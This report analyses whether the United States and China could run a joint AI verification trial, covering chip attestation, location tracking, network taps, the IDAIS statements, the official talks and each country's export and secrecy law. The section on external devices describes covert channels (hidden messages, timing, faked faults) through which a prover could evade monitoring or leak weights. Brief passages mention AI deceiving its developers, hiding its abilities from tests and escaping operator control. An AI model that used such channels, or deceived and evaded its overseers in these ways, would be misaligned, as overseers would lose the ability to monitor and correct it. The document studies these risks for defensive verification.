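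Neither side has much reason to trust the security features built into AI chips. Baker and colleagues report that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. They add that Nvidia's leading AI chips lack a region reserved for security functions, and that manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in finished hardware. By their figures, replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

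The listed failures come from Western companies, so they don't show how secure Chinese AI chips are. Before a trial could use attestation in both countries, Chinese manufacturers would have to disclose what their chips can sign, who holds the keys and how outsiders could test the chips.

Beijing has already shown how it might react to such features in American chips. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" (hidden means of access) in the H20, an AI chip it sells in China. The regulator, quoted by TRT World, said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. About two weeks earlier, the Trump administration had let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China,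 as CTV News noted.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* explains that Chinese law does not normally treat a summons as a penalty. In August the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which also opposes any law requiring remote controls in chips. It cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws. Nvidia does support optional monitoring software that the customer controls. A verifier from a rival country would need something stricter, because a customer who controls the software might be able to falsify its reports.

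Neither the regulator's reasons nor Nvidia's assurances establish whether the H20 has a backdoor. That same month, Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relayed a Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put location trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The trackers were not part of the chips themselves, but the news is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

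Washington has since decided to allow sales of the more powerful H200 as well. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) see no sign that the decision has changed China's drive to build its own AI chips and software. A method that works only on Nvidia hardware may therefore cover less and less of China's computing.

### American proposals for location checks

The lawmakers' proposal that the Chinese regulator complained about is still under consideration. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required that, before it could be exported, every covered chip have a way to verify its location, starting within a year of the law's passage.

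The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by voice vote in March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the new urgency to an indictment a week earlier, in which a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was charged with allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. This version is more flexible. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) quotes a clause that would accept periodic audits at the buyer's premises, but objects that buyers could move chips before a scheduled visit.

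In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would include the act. By mid-November Congress was still negotiating, and Rehman expected a final text in December.

The industry has given mixed signals about whether location checks would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the required tracking "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

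Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compared five ways to check a chip's location, as one of them explains in the interview *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Only physical inspections and timed signals between the chip and trusted servers met all four of their criteria: verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In each of more than 10 million simulated scenarios, timed signals found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did.

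These checks would serve American law enforcement, and China would get no matching right to check American chips. If the act passes, Chinese officials will probably find it harder to see attestation as a neutral scientific tool, because chips from the same companies may be reporting their location to American authorities. Some verification proposals would add to the suspicion. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would slow down unless they regularly received a digital license confirming compliance. Whoever issued the licenses would have much the same power over the chips that the Chinese regulator feared. One possible safeguard is to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

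### Devices outside the chip

Many engineers would rather not depend on either country's chips, and the external devices that the Berkeley workshop settled on avoid that dependence. But Cankaya reports that participants also found almost no one in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties, so the near-consensus on external devices lacks Chinese input.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explains how such a device could work. Each side supplies the components it relies on and uses splitters in the cables to monitor what the other side's components send out. The device also overwrites certain random numbers in the network traffic, because the prover could use them to hide messages. Whoever chose the replacements could hide messages too, so the two sides choose them together. Each side commits to a string of bits before either reveals its string.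 The device then writes 1 where the two bits differ and 0 where they match. As long as one side picked its bits at random, the other can't control the result.

The verifier still receives only hashes, though their number and timing might show how busy the data center is.

The device is less effective at stopping a prover from smuggling out the results of secret work. Some information could still escape through the timing of traffic, small variations in a model's answers, or faked faults. In the paper's worst case, with 200,000 chips at full load, the answers alone could leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact recomputation would close most of this gap. The design still needs practical tests and attempts by security specialists to defeat it.

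Methods that avoid trusting the chips depend more on access to the building. Checking that the taps cover every cable would probably require foreign inspectors or cameras on site. For the sealed cluster, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the computers while the host controls an outer room around them. The host would block radio signals and check that nobody left with a storage device.

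*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) considers verification one of the safer subjects for joint research, because confirming a known claim seldom makes anyone's AI more capable. It warns that inspectors could learn about a data center's hardware and security systems, and that a partner could plant a "verification backdoor" that would let it fake compliance later. To guard against backdoors, it proposes publishing the designs and paying people who find flaws.

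### What each side has asked for

Among the Chinese sources here, Dong, the Tsinghua scholar who invited scientists to develop independent checks, states preferences most clearly. Dong wants third parties to run safety tests that others can repeat. Dong also wants AI systems to keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, with cryptographic proofs to protect the weights and data. Dong says the checks should be continuous and "jointly designed", and that work on them should not wait until the two countries trust each other.

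Dong objects to standards that American institutions write for American products. Dong argues that Beijing sees an evaluation system built on American companies' closed models as inseparable from those companies' interests. Dong also complains that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy that make export controls look respectable. These are one scholar's views and do not commit the Chinese government, but the regulator's suspicion of Nvidia is consistent with them.

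According to Dong, open safety pledges do little to reassure Washington without external verification. American sources support this indirectly. Asked in May 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance said he did not know whether the United States could, because China might not pause too. The Chip Security Act's audits and location checks also show that Congress wants evidence that doesn't depend on a buyer's word, though that evidence covers where chips are, not what they compute.

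Both countries have reasons to want outside evidence, but they are likely to disagree about who designs the test and whose hardware produces the result. They also have different secrets to protect. American companies keep the weights of their leading models private, while many leading Chinese models are free to download, so a leak of weights would usually harm the American side more. China may worry more about revealing how many advanced chips it has and where it got them.

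On this evidence, jointly designed and built taps look easiest for both sides to accept, provided the host chooses the building. Both could also accept recomputation if the model is already public. Attestation is better suited to a supporting role. The ratings in the table below are judgments based on the evidence above, and the objections are inferences, not official positions.

| Method | Hardware both sides must trust | Information leaked | Fit with both countries' chips | Likely objection in Washington | Likely objection in Beijing |
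|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and metering power | Little: seals, cameras and meters | Medium: building layout, number of chips, pace of work | Good | Shows too little about what the chips are doing | Exposes the size and origin of China's chip supply |
| Location checks by timed signals | Much: the chip's key and the servers | Low: the chip's rough position | Uncertain: each manufacturer must support them | Chinese companies could copy or misuse their own chips' keys | Resembles American tracking and might lead to remote shutdown |
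| Attestation | Much: the chip, its key and its manufacturer | Low if the chip is secure | Uncertain: Chinese chips need separate study | Chinese chips could sign false statements | American companies control the keys |
| Network taps | Little: each side can inspect simple parts | Low to medium: perhaps how busy the site is | Good: the make of chip hardly matters | Chinese equipment on the cables of an American data center | American equipment on Chinese cables, and inspectors on site |
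| Recomputation in a sealed cluster | Medium: computers from both sides | High if the seal fails: weights and customer data | Fair: software must reproduce each chip's rounding | Could expose the weights of closed models | Could expose customer data, or depend on American chips |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Very little: mainly published mathematics and software | Low: often the model's architecture | Fair: exact rounding is unsolved | Too slow for the largest models | American researchers might write the software and standards |
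| Memory wipes | Medium: timing equipment and measured chip speeds | Low | Fair: engineers must measure each type of chip | Interrupts paying work, and data might survive elsewhere | Foreign-designed software takes over Chinese machines |
| Model tests in a sealed facility | Much: the computers that hold the model | Low if sealed: a score | Fair: the facility must run both countries' models | Puts closed weights at risk, and a model could hide its abilities | American institutions might choose the tests and thresholds |

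## What American and Chinese experts and officials have said about verification

American and Chinese scientists have been asking for joint work on AI verification since 2024. Their governments have agreed to discuss AI risks and to warn each other of incidents, but the published terms do not include verification or a joint trial.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The best-known unofficial series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell founded the series in October 2023 with Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2024 the group met in Beijing and proposed red lines under which AI systems should not copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, carry out cyberattacks or help anyone build weapons of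 mass destruction. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the proposal to them.

Verification became a main demand that September in Venice. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the signatories asked governments to prepare for dangerous AI in three ways:

- National AI safety authorities would register models, report incidents and make emergency plans together.
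- Developers would have to show that a model was safe before releasing it, if its abilities exceeded a set threshold.
- Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and verification.

The signatories wanted the research funding to grow to "a significant fraction" of what the world spends on AI research and development. It would pay for privacy-preserving methods that let a government confirm a developer's test results or check that promised safeguards are in place. The signatories thought states might later use such methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs, for instance. They listed independent audits, software records and mechanisms on AI chips as possible sources of evidence.

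The signatories came closest to proposing a joint experiment when they called for "international collaborations developing and stress-testing verification methods". They did not say whether governments should take part, whose machines the researchers would use, or when the work should start. They also suggested that states could enforce safety standards by restricting market access. A joint experiment would not carry that threat because it would not determine whether anyone had complied.

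About 30 people signed in Venice, roughly a third of them from mainland China. The Chinese signatories included Yao, former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the AI company Zhipu. The others included neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and a researcher at Anthropic. An official of Singapore's technology regulator signed, but no serving American official did.

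The next meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, dealt mainly with evidence that AI systems can deceive the people who build them. The signatories wanted governments to require safety testing and monitoring, and called for research on systems that are safe by design. They also asked for "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two signatories worked at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, and another had co-founded the Chinese AI company StepFun.

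A red line against deception is hard to verify. Engineers are developing methods that can show which model is running or how much computing a job used, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board does not expect verifiers to determine a model's intentions. Verifying the red line would require replacing the general rule with statements that a check can confirm or refute.

In London in April 2026, the group turned to hacking and biological weapons. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports the main warning, that people with little technical skill would gain some state-level hacking abilities within a year. The signatories said that leading AI countries, "the US and China in particular", had a special responsibility to coordinate, but they did not ask the two countries to verify each other's conduct. In the English text Tsinghua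 published, "verification" refers only to checking users' identities and to mathematical proofs that software is correct.

The focus on terrorists and criminals may explain the omission, because two governments that both fear them can exchange warnings without first checking each other's honesty. The signatories also wanted each leading AI country to build its own capacity to test models, and a government can test a model without help if the weights are public.

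Verification would also matter if the two countries adopted another London proposal. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to put these rules in a "legal compact". If both countries delayed their most dangerous models, each would want to know whether the other was secretly using a model it had promised to hold back. The signatories also wanted "the default posture" to be preparing before new abilities appear, which is an argument for starting early.

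### The joint Chinese and Western paper of November 2026

The most direct unofficial treatment of the subject is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November 2026. Its twelve authors include Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar of AI policy, and Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. Shih and colleagues argue that verification can make countries more confident that others are keeping shared safety commitments, which could allow the United States and China to cooperate on more cross-border risks.

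The paper draws on past cooperation to examine the possibilities and limits of US–China work on verification. It then discusses how to turn broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims", a problem the Shanghai statement left open. For example, two governments that want to keep a dangerous model out of use could start with the claim that a data center is running only models from an agreed list. They could test that claim by comparing hashes and re-running a sample of the work. This would not show that the listed models are harmless, so the governments would still need safety tests to decide which models to list.

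Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to checking claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. These labels look similar to the three sources of evidence in the Venice statement, which were audits, software and chips. They describe the approaches as complementary, so two countries could combine them.

The paper also considers how to carry out research and development that both countries trust. During the nuclear test ban negotiations in January 1959, the Soviet side suspected a political motive when American negotiators presented seismic data that Soviet scientists had not helped to collect. An AI verification method that either country developed and tested alone could meet the same suspicion in the other, however accurate it was.

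Shih and colleagues conclude that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will require more research and testing, as well as contact with public authorities and companies. This supports trying methods out, but the researchers have no data center to offer and cannot commit either government.

The Chinese authors' participation matters because the Berkeley workshop on verification found almost nobody in mainland China working on AI verification for treaties. At least a few Chinese scholars are now writing about it. Lu also contributed to Xiao, Sun and colleagues' *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a recent essay collection from Tsinghua University, but its essays are mainly about advanced AI, military uses and disinformation.

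A trial would also need Chinese engineers who can build network taps, attack them and judge the results. The Carnegie Endowment notes that technical safety research on the most advanced models is newer in China than in the United States. This might be a reason to begin with joint training or a very small trial, since Chinese officials are unlikely to accept an instrument that no Chinese specialist has taken apart.

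### Other research and private talks

Before the November paper, researchers had examined whether rivals could work together on verification without helping each other too much. Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation on a topic would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give the other side an opportunity to do harm, and they consider verification one of the safer topics. Their reasoning supports joint research in general, but the risks of a particular trial would depend on the building, the equipment and the people involved.

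Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and company documents from the two countries. They found that both sides worry about the reliability and transparency of AI systems, among other things. This makes talks easier, but it does not show that either side would let the other measure anything.

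Many of these texts come from the same small group of people. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum signed the Venice and Shanghai statements and co-wrote all three papers just described. Ding and the AI researcher Sören Mindermann each worked on two of the papers. Agreement among the texts is therefore weaker evidence of wide support than their number suggests.

Scholars at Brookings and Tsinghua University have worked on a common vocabulary, which is a more basic need. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, includes their dialogue and its bilingual AI glossary in a survey of joint research. A glossary helps with verification because both sides must understand a claim the same way. For example, the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a promise to test a model's *anquan* could refer to accidents,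 hackers or both.

The essay argues that research cooperation grew under the second Trump administration while policy cooperation broke down. The official dialogue the two governments agreed on in September 2026 weakens this contrast, but it still holds for verification, where nearly all the visible work is unofficial.

Other recent exchanges have dealt with crises and national rules. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026, members of a US–China security dialogue warned that an AI system might interfere with a nuclear command network or start a military cyber operation. Leaders could have only minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked. Recomputing samples from a log would be too slow to help in those minutes, but reliable records could help investigators determine afterward whether a model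 had acted without orders.

Brookings' *How China and the US will regulate AI models for safety* (2026) announced a public discussion on 6 October that would focus instead on how each country is moving toward safety rules for models. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) presented a Brookings discussion that week as a search for workable forms of dialogue. Domestic rules could eventually supply claims for a joint trial to test, such as a company's statement that it had released only the model it had tested. But a government can enforce such rules without admitting foreign inspectors.

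### The AI developers' request of July 2026

According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing the frontier of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. The paper also argues that verification technology would let the United States and China slow down without simply trusting each other.

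Amodo describes the request as one made to a single government about developing tools, not as a proposal for a trial with China. The two are connected, however, because a country that slows down alone may lose its lead, as Vice President Vance worried in 2025. Tools that worked only in American data centers would not address that concern.

The request also matters because private companies own many of the data centers where an AI trial could take place, and a company that supports the purpose might lend a room or some engineers. But support from a company's leading figures does not commit the company, and signing a general request for tools is much easier than agreeing to admit Chinese visitors.

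The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, discussed "pacing the frontier" before the official AI talks of September 2026. It argued that efforts to control AI are shorter on time than on chips, energy or money, and that the two countries could begin to create that time at their September meeting. Its proposals included a joint statement by Presidents Trump and Xi after the meeting.

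Chinese commentators see some agreement among the companies too. An article from CISS, Tsinghua University's center for international security, says that heads of leading AI laboratories in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities. It mentions Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and Liang Wenfeng, head of China's DeepSeek. It urges both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose if they want the renewed official dialogue to succeed.

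### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments described the meeting in separate statements and announced no joint measures. That November, President Biden and President Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement included no way to verify compliance. Sandia National Laboratories later suggested using it as the basis for a wider dialogue on military AI.

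The current official talks go back to the Beijing summit of May 2026. Asia Society counts the planned AI dialogue among the summit's most important results, but notes that Beijing announced it as a formal outcome while Washington had not issued a similar statement. So it was hard to tell how firmly the Americans had committed at that stage.

The first session of the AI dialogue took place in September as part of the eighth round of US–China trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) cites a Chinese Commerce Ministry statement placing the dialogue under the two countries' economic consultation mechanism. The same round covered tariff reductions and new councils on trade and investment. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September.

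This arrangement gives AI a regular place in talks that both presidents care about, but the officials who run those talks specialize in trade and finance. A joint AI trial would need a group of technical specialists, like the one that helped the diplomats in 1987, but the September announcements did not create one. Because these talks also cover trade, either government could hold up technical cooperation to gain an advantage in a tariff dispute.

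After the September session, the two sides had agreed to keep talking about AI safety. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security was still only a proposal. Experts they consulted thought the two rivals might cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management.

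Within a week of the proposal, the two countries agreed to the alert system, a communication channel for AI-related incidents, during Xi's state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), they also agreed to establish a dialogue to "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits", with another round in November. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the White House called this the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue".

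The agreed measures are an exchange of views and a way to send warnings. Xinhua's announcement does not mention verification, shared instruments, visits to data centers or a joint experiment. The exchange could include all of these subjects, but neither government has publicly promised that it will.

Much about the incident channel was also still undecided two months later. Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be before a government should report it.

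A warning system depends on each government being willing to report its own problems and on the other believing the report. If Washington said that an American model had escaped its operators' control, Beijing might suspect a cover story for a deliberate attack. Network records that both sides trusted could make such a warning more credible. Verification of this kind would be useful even without limits on AI, but the September agreement does not provide for it.

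The November session was still upcoming as of 17 November. It is unclear whether it took place by the end of the month or what it produced.

### What official speeches show about Chinese views

Chinese leaders have spoken in favor of international AI governance for some time. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects such remarks, including Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible". Another statement in the collection is about making sure that humanity can "press the stop button at critical moments", but a country can build such a button for its own systems without giving other countries a way to check that it works.

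Xi went further in July 2026, when he opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai and spoke about losing control of AI. Scholars writing in DigiChina's *Forum* identify this as his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically, but warn against reading too much into it. His distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks might refer to flaws in the models. But an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal used a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's judgment and power.

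This difference affects what a trial would be for. A government worried about models escaping their operators has a direct interest in knowing what is running in foreign data centers, while one more concerned that AI will weaken people's judgment has less to gain from counting operations or comparing hashes. Xi's speech therefore shows that officials can discuss loss of control openly, but not that they want the monitoring some safety researchers propose.

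The conference was also multilateral. The chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026) lists the president of Kazakhstan and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand among the guests. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) is a Brookings briefing paper for an expert dialogue that month. If Beijing's choice of forum reflects a preference for broad international settings, it might find a trial easier to accept with a third country or an international body involved. This is an inference, and no Chinese official has publicly made such an offer.

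### How far unofficial texts reflect government views

Several Chinese participants have good access to their government. After the 2025 Shanghai meeting, the IDAIS scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that Hinton also discussed AI safety privately with Chinese officials. It adds that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned at the Shanghai conference about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control.

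Chinese experts have also created their own institutions. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal step for the country's governance of advanced AI, but say it faces substantial challenges at home. The association hosted the Shanghai conference's first plenary session on AI safety in 2025. It is an obvious partner for foreign scientists, but the state would have to authorize foreign inspectors to enter a data center.

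Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had military permission to meet American physicists in 1988, and a leader of the weapons program followed the talks closely. If the authorities still oversee such contacts this way, a Chinese expert's presence at a sensitive meeting suggests that they tolerate the subject and may want to learn from the discussion, but it does not mean that they agree with the final statement. Dong's call for jointly designed checks is likewise a scholar's view, and it goes further than any official Chinese text on the September agreement.

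American participants probably reveal even less about their government's position. They are mostly professors, company employees and researchers at independent institutes, and some openly disagree with the administration. A Chinese official would learn from the Venice statement what many leading scientists want, but little about what the Treasury or the Pentagon would permit.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, says that early consensus statements from the unofficial talks, such as those from Ditchley Park and Beijing, informed later official negotiations. This is plausible, but influence is hard to prove when officials hear the same ideas from many people.

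Comparing the Venice statement with the September 2026 agreement gives a rough idea of what governments have been willing to adopt. In the statement, scientists asked for incident reporting, proof of safety before release, and international research on verification. Two years later, the governments agreed on a channel for incidents. They may have reached the idea independently, since nuclear hotlines were an obvious model. Incident reporting is also the least demanding item on the list, because each government decides what to report and does not have to admit foreign inspectors to its facilities.

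## Whether distrust and export controls rule an experiment out

Skeptics can make a simple case that a joint trial is impossible for now. It has four premises:

1. The law forbids it.
2. Each government believes the other would use it to spy or to catch up.
3. Neither government wants limits on AI that would need verifying.
4. Domestic politics would punish whoever agreed.

The law would rule out a trial if it prohibited every version of one. Suspicion, lack of interest and political risk can only make a trial unlikely, but they may turn out to be larger obstacles than the law.

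### American rules on chips and remote access

Most American controls on AI hardware are in the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the regulations apply to everything located in the United States, whoever made it, and to American products anywhere in the world. Whether an item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for.

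Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to China or to a company headquartered there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that in November 2026 Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. A trial in China could therefore use H200s or Chinese chips, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

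However, the US has licensed many chips for export to China. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) describes records that a congressional committee published on 19 November. Companies had asked to send 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved about a quarter of them, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent. It is unclear how many arrived. Having approved exports on this scale, the US government could also license the eight or sixteen chips in a test rack if it wanted to.

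Until recently, Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to import. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts this by requiring exporters to get a license if they know that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China a significant amount of computing power. BIS reviews license applications case by case. Data centers that were already serving such customers have 90 days to obtain a license if they want to continue.

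Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800, and the threshold equals about 760 H200s. The imaginary hall of 1,000 chips would exceed the threshold if the chips were H200s. Lucid Computing's testbed of sixteen H100s, which are equally fast by this measure, would reach about 2 percent of it. Operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work among several linked data centers, because BIS adds their computing power together.

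The new rule covers shipments out of the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. As written, it does not appear to restrict remote access to machines that never leave the United States. It complicates the choice of a neutral host, because shipping advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil now also requires a license. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so some of these details could change.

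Export controls could also complicate a trial on Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate American rules, because it presumed they had been designed or made with American technology without permission. It said it would not punish people who obtained a chip only to analyze its technical capabilities. A joint trial might not fit that exception, since its purpose would be to run a workload and check the records. American participants would want written permission before working with an Ascend server, even in Beijing.

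### Sharing knowledge with Chinese specialists

Export controls can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese visitor, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a "deemed export". According to BIS's *Deemed exports*, the rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, so it does not cover many Chinese-born researchers in the United States.

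A conversation or visual inspection can count as a release of technology, but only if it reveals something controlled. A visitor who sees the outside of a rack learns little beyond what its manufacturer has published. The deemed-export rule also covers human-readable source code, but not compiled programs. So an American host could more easily run verification software in front of Chinese specialists than give them unpublished source code to study.

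These controls do not cover published knowledge or the results of "fundamental research", meaning scientific work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share, though encryption software must meet some extra conditions. BIS confirms that even an organization on the Entity List, the American blacklist of foreign companies and institutes, can take part in fundamental research without a license. The list includes Huawei and the AI developer Zhipu, whose chief scientist signed the Venice statement on AI safety.

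The research exemption has three limits that would affect a trial:

- It covers information and software, but not equipment. Shipping a server to a Chinese university is still an export.
- It does not cover controlled knowledge that someone supplies so that the research can take place. A chip company cannot explain an unpublished design to a Chinese partner just because the partner will publish the results.
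- The researchers must be free to publish. A sponsor may check a paper for its own trade secrets, and government laboratories may review their scientists' work, but a general right to suppress the results ends the exemption.

The 1988 experiment would have failed the last condition, because the US government refused to release the official yield of the Soviet explosion. An AI trial modeled closely on it would need licenses wherever it involved controlled technology, while an open trial using a public model and published instruments would need far fewer. But a host may want to keep an embarrassing result quiet, and both sides may prefer not to publish a successful attack on a method they hope to use later.

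Export controls have a separate exemption for work on public technical standards, but it covers only lightly controlled technology and some cryptography. Specialists from both countries could probably use it to write a standard for network taps, but they could not use it to exchange the design secrets of AI chips.

The latest changes removed one control, a license requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Biden administration created it, and the Trump administration never enforced it before abolishing it. BIS can still impose a license requirement by writing to a particular company, as it did when it stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025, and American developers have strong commercial reasons not to send their weights abroad.

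### Agencies with special restrictions

For decades, the 1979 US–China science and technology agreement gave government scientists a general framework for working together. When the two countries renewed it in December 2024, they narrowed it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies, a category in which Washington includes AI. The agreement therefore provides little basis for a joint AI verification experiment. But the two governments could still sign a separate agreement for one, as the American and Soviet foreign ministers did in May 1988.

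Since 2011, Congress has also barred NASA and the White House science office from spending money on bilateral work with China, under a clause known as the Wolf Amendment. They can go ahead if a law specifically authorizes the work, or if they consult the FBI and certify to Congress that it carries no risk of passing sensitive technology or data to China. It is hard to certify that a visit to a data center carries no such risk. The clause does not apply to the Commerce, Energy or Treasury departments.

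A December 2024 US defense law bars most Chinese citizens from the non-public areas of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. Those laboratories have the most experience in the United States with instruments that two rivals must both trust, and their staff could still help design a trial held elsewhere.

### China's rules on data, secrets and technology

Chinese law relies less on fixed thresholds and leaves more to officials. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires a government security review before "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy, goes abroad. Rules issued in March 2024 eased this process. They let data from academic cooperation leave without a review if it contains no personal information or important data, and they let companies assume their data is not "important" unless the authorities have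 said otherwise. The logs of a trial that used invented questions would probably qualify, but real customers' conversations would not.

The same law forbids organizations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without official approval. That is a reason to keep BIS, which investigates export crimes, off the American team.

Chinese secrecy law is a bigger obstacle. The current State Secrets Law, which took effect in May 2024, covers economic and scientific secrets as well as military ones. It also requires state bodies to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could do harm if leaked. The number and origin of the chips in a state-owned data center could easily fall into one of these categories.

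The revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, goes further. Espionage used to mean mainly the theft of state secrets and intelligence, but it can now involve any documents, data or objects related to national security and interests, a phrase the law does not define. Without written permission from the authorities, a foreign engineer who attached a recording device to a Chinese data center's cables would be taking a serious personal risk, as would the Chinese engineer who gave them access.

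China also controls exports of technology. Its government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license, and in 2020 it added several AI technologies, including software that recommends content to users. Companies need preliminary approval before they begin serious negotiations about exporting a restricted technology. A separate law, the Export Control Law of 2020, covers goods and knowledge with military uses. It applies when a Chinese citizen or company provides them to a foreigner, much as the American rule on deemed exports does.

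A trial would have to comply with both countries' export controls, because a license from one country is no defense in the other. The table sorts the likely activities based on a reading of the rules, but only the authorities could settle a particular case. In the US, organizers can ask BIS for an advisory opinion beforehand.

| Activity | American law | Chinese law |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing instrument designs and results | Allowed, with extra conditions for encryption software | Allowed unless they contain secrets or listed technology |
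| Running a public model on each country's own machines and exchanging hashes | Allowed if each side uses chips it may lawfully operate | Generally allowed if the logs contain no personal or important data |
| Letting foreign specialists watch a test | Allowed if they see no controlled technology | Needs official permission in practice |
| Showing them unpublished chip designs | License | License, or barred if the designs are secret |
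| Bringing in a network tap and recording traffic | License in some cases, depending on the parts | Official permission, without which it could count as espionage |
| Sending H200 servers to China | License | No Chinese export license, but officials could block the import |
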